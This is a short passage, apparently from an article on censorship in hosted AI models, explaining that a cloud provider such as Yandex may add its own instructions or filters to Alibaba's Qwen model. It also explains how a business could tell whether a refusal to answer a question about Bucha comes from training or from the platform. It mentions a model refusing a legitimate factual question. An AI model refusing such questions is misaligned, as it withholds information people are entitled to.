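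Cloud platforms are another possible source of constraints. A Russian business that uses Qwen through Yandex's cloud doesn't go through Alibaba's service, but Yandex could add its own instructions or filters. If the model refuses a question about Bucha, the business would have to run the same Qwen version itself to learn whether the refusal came from Alibaba's training or Yandex's platform.
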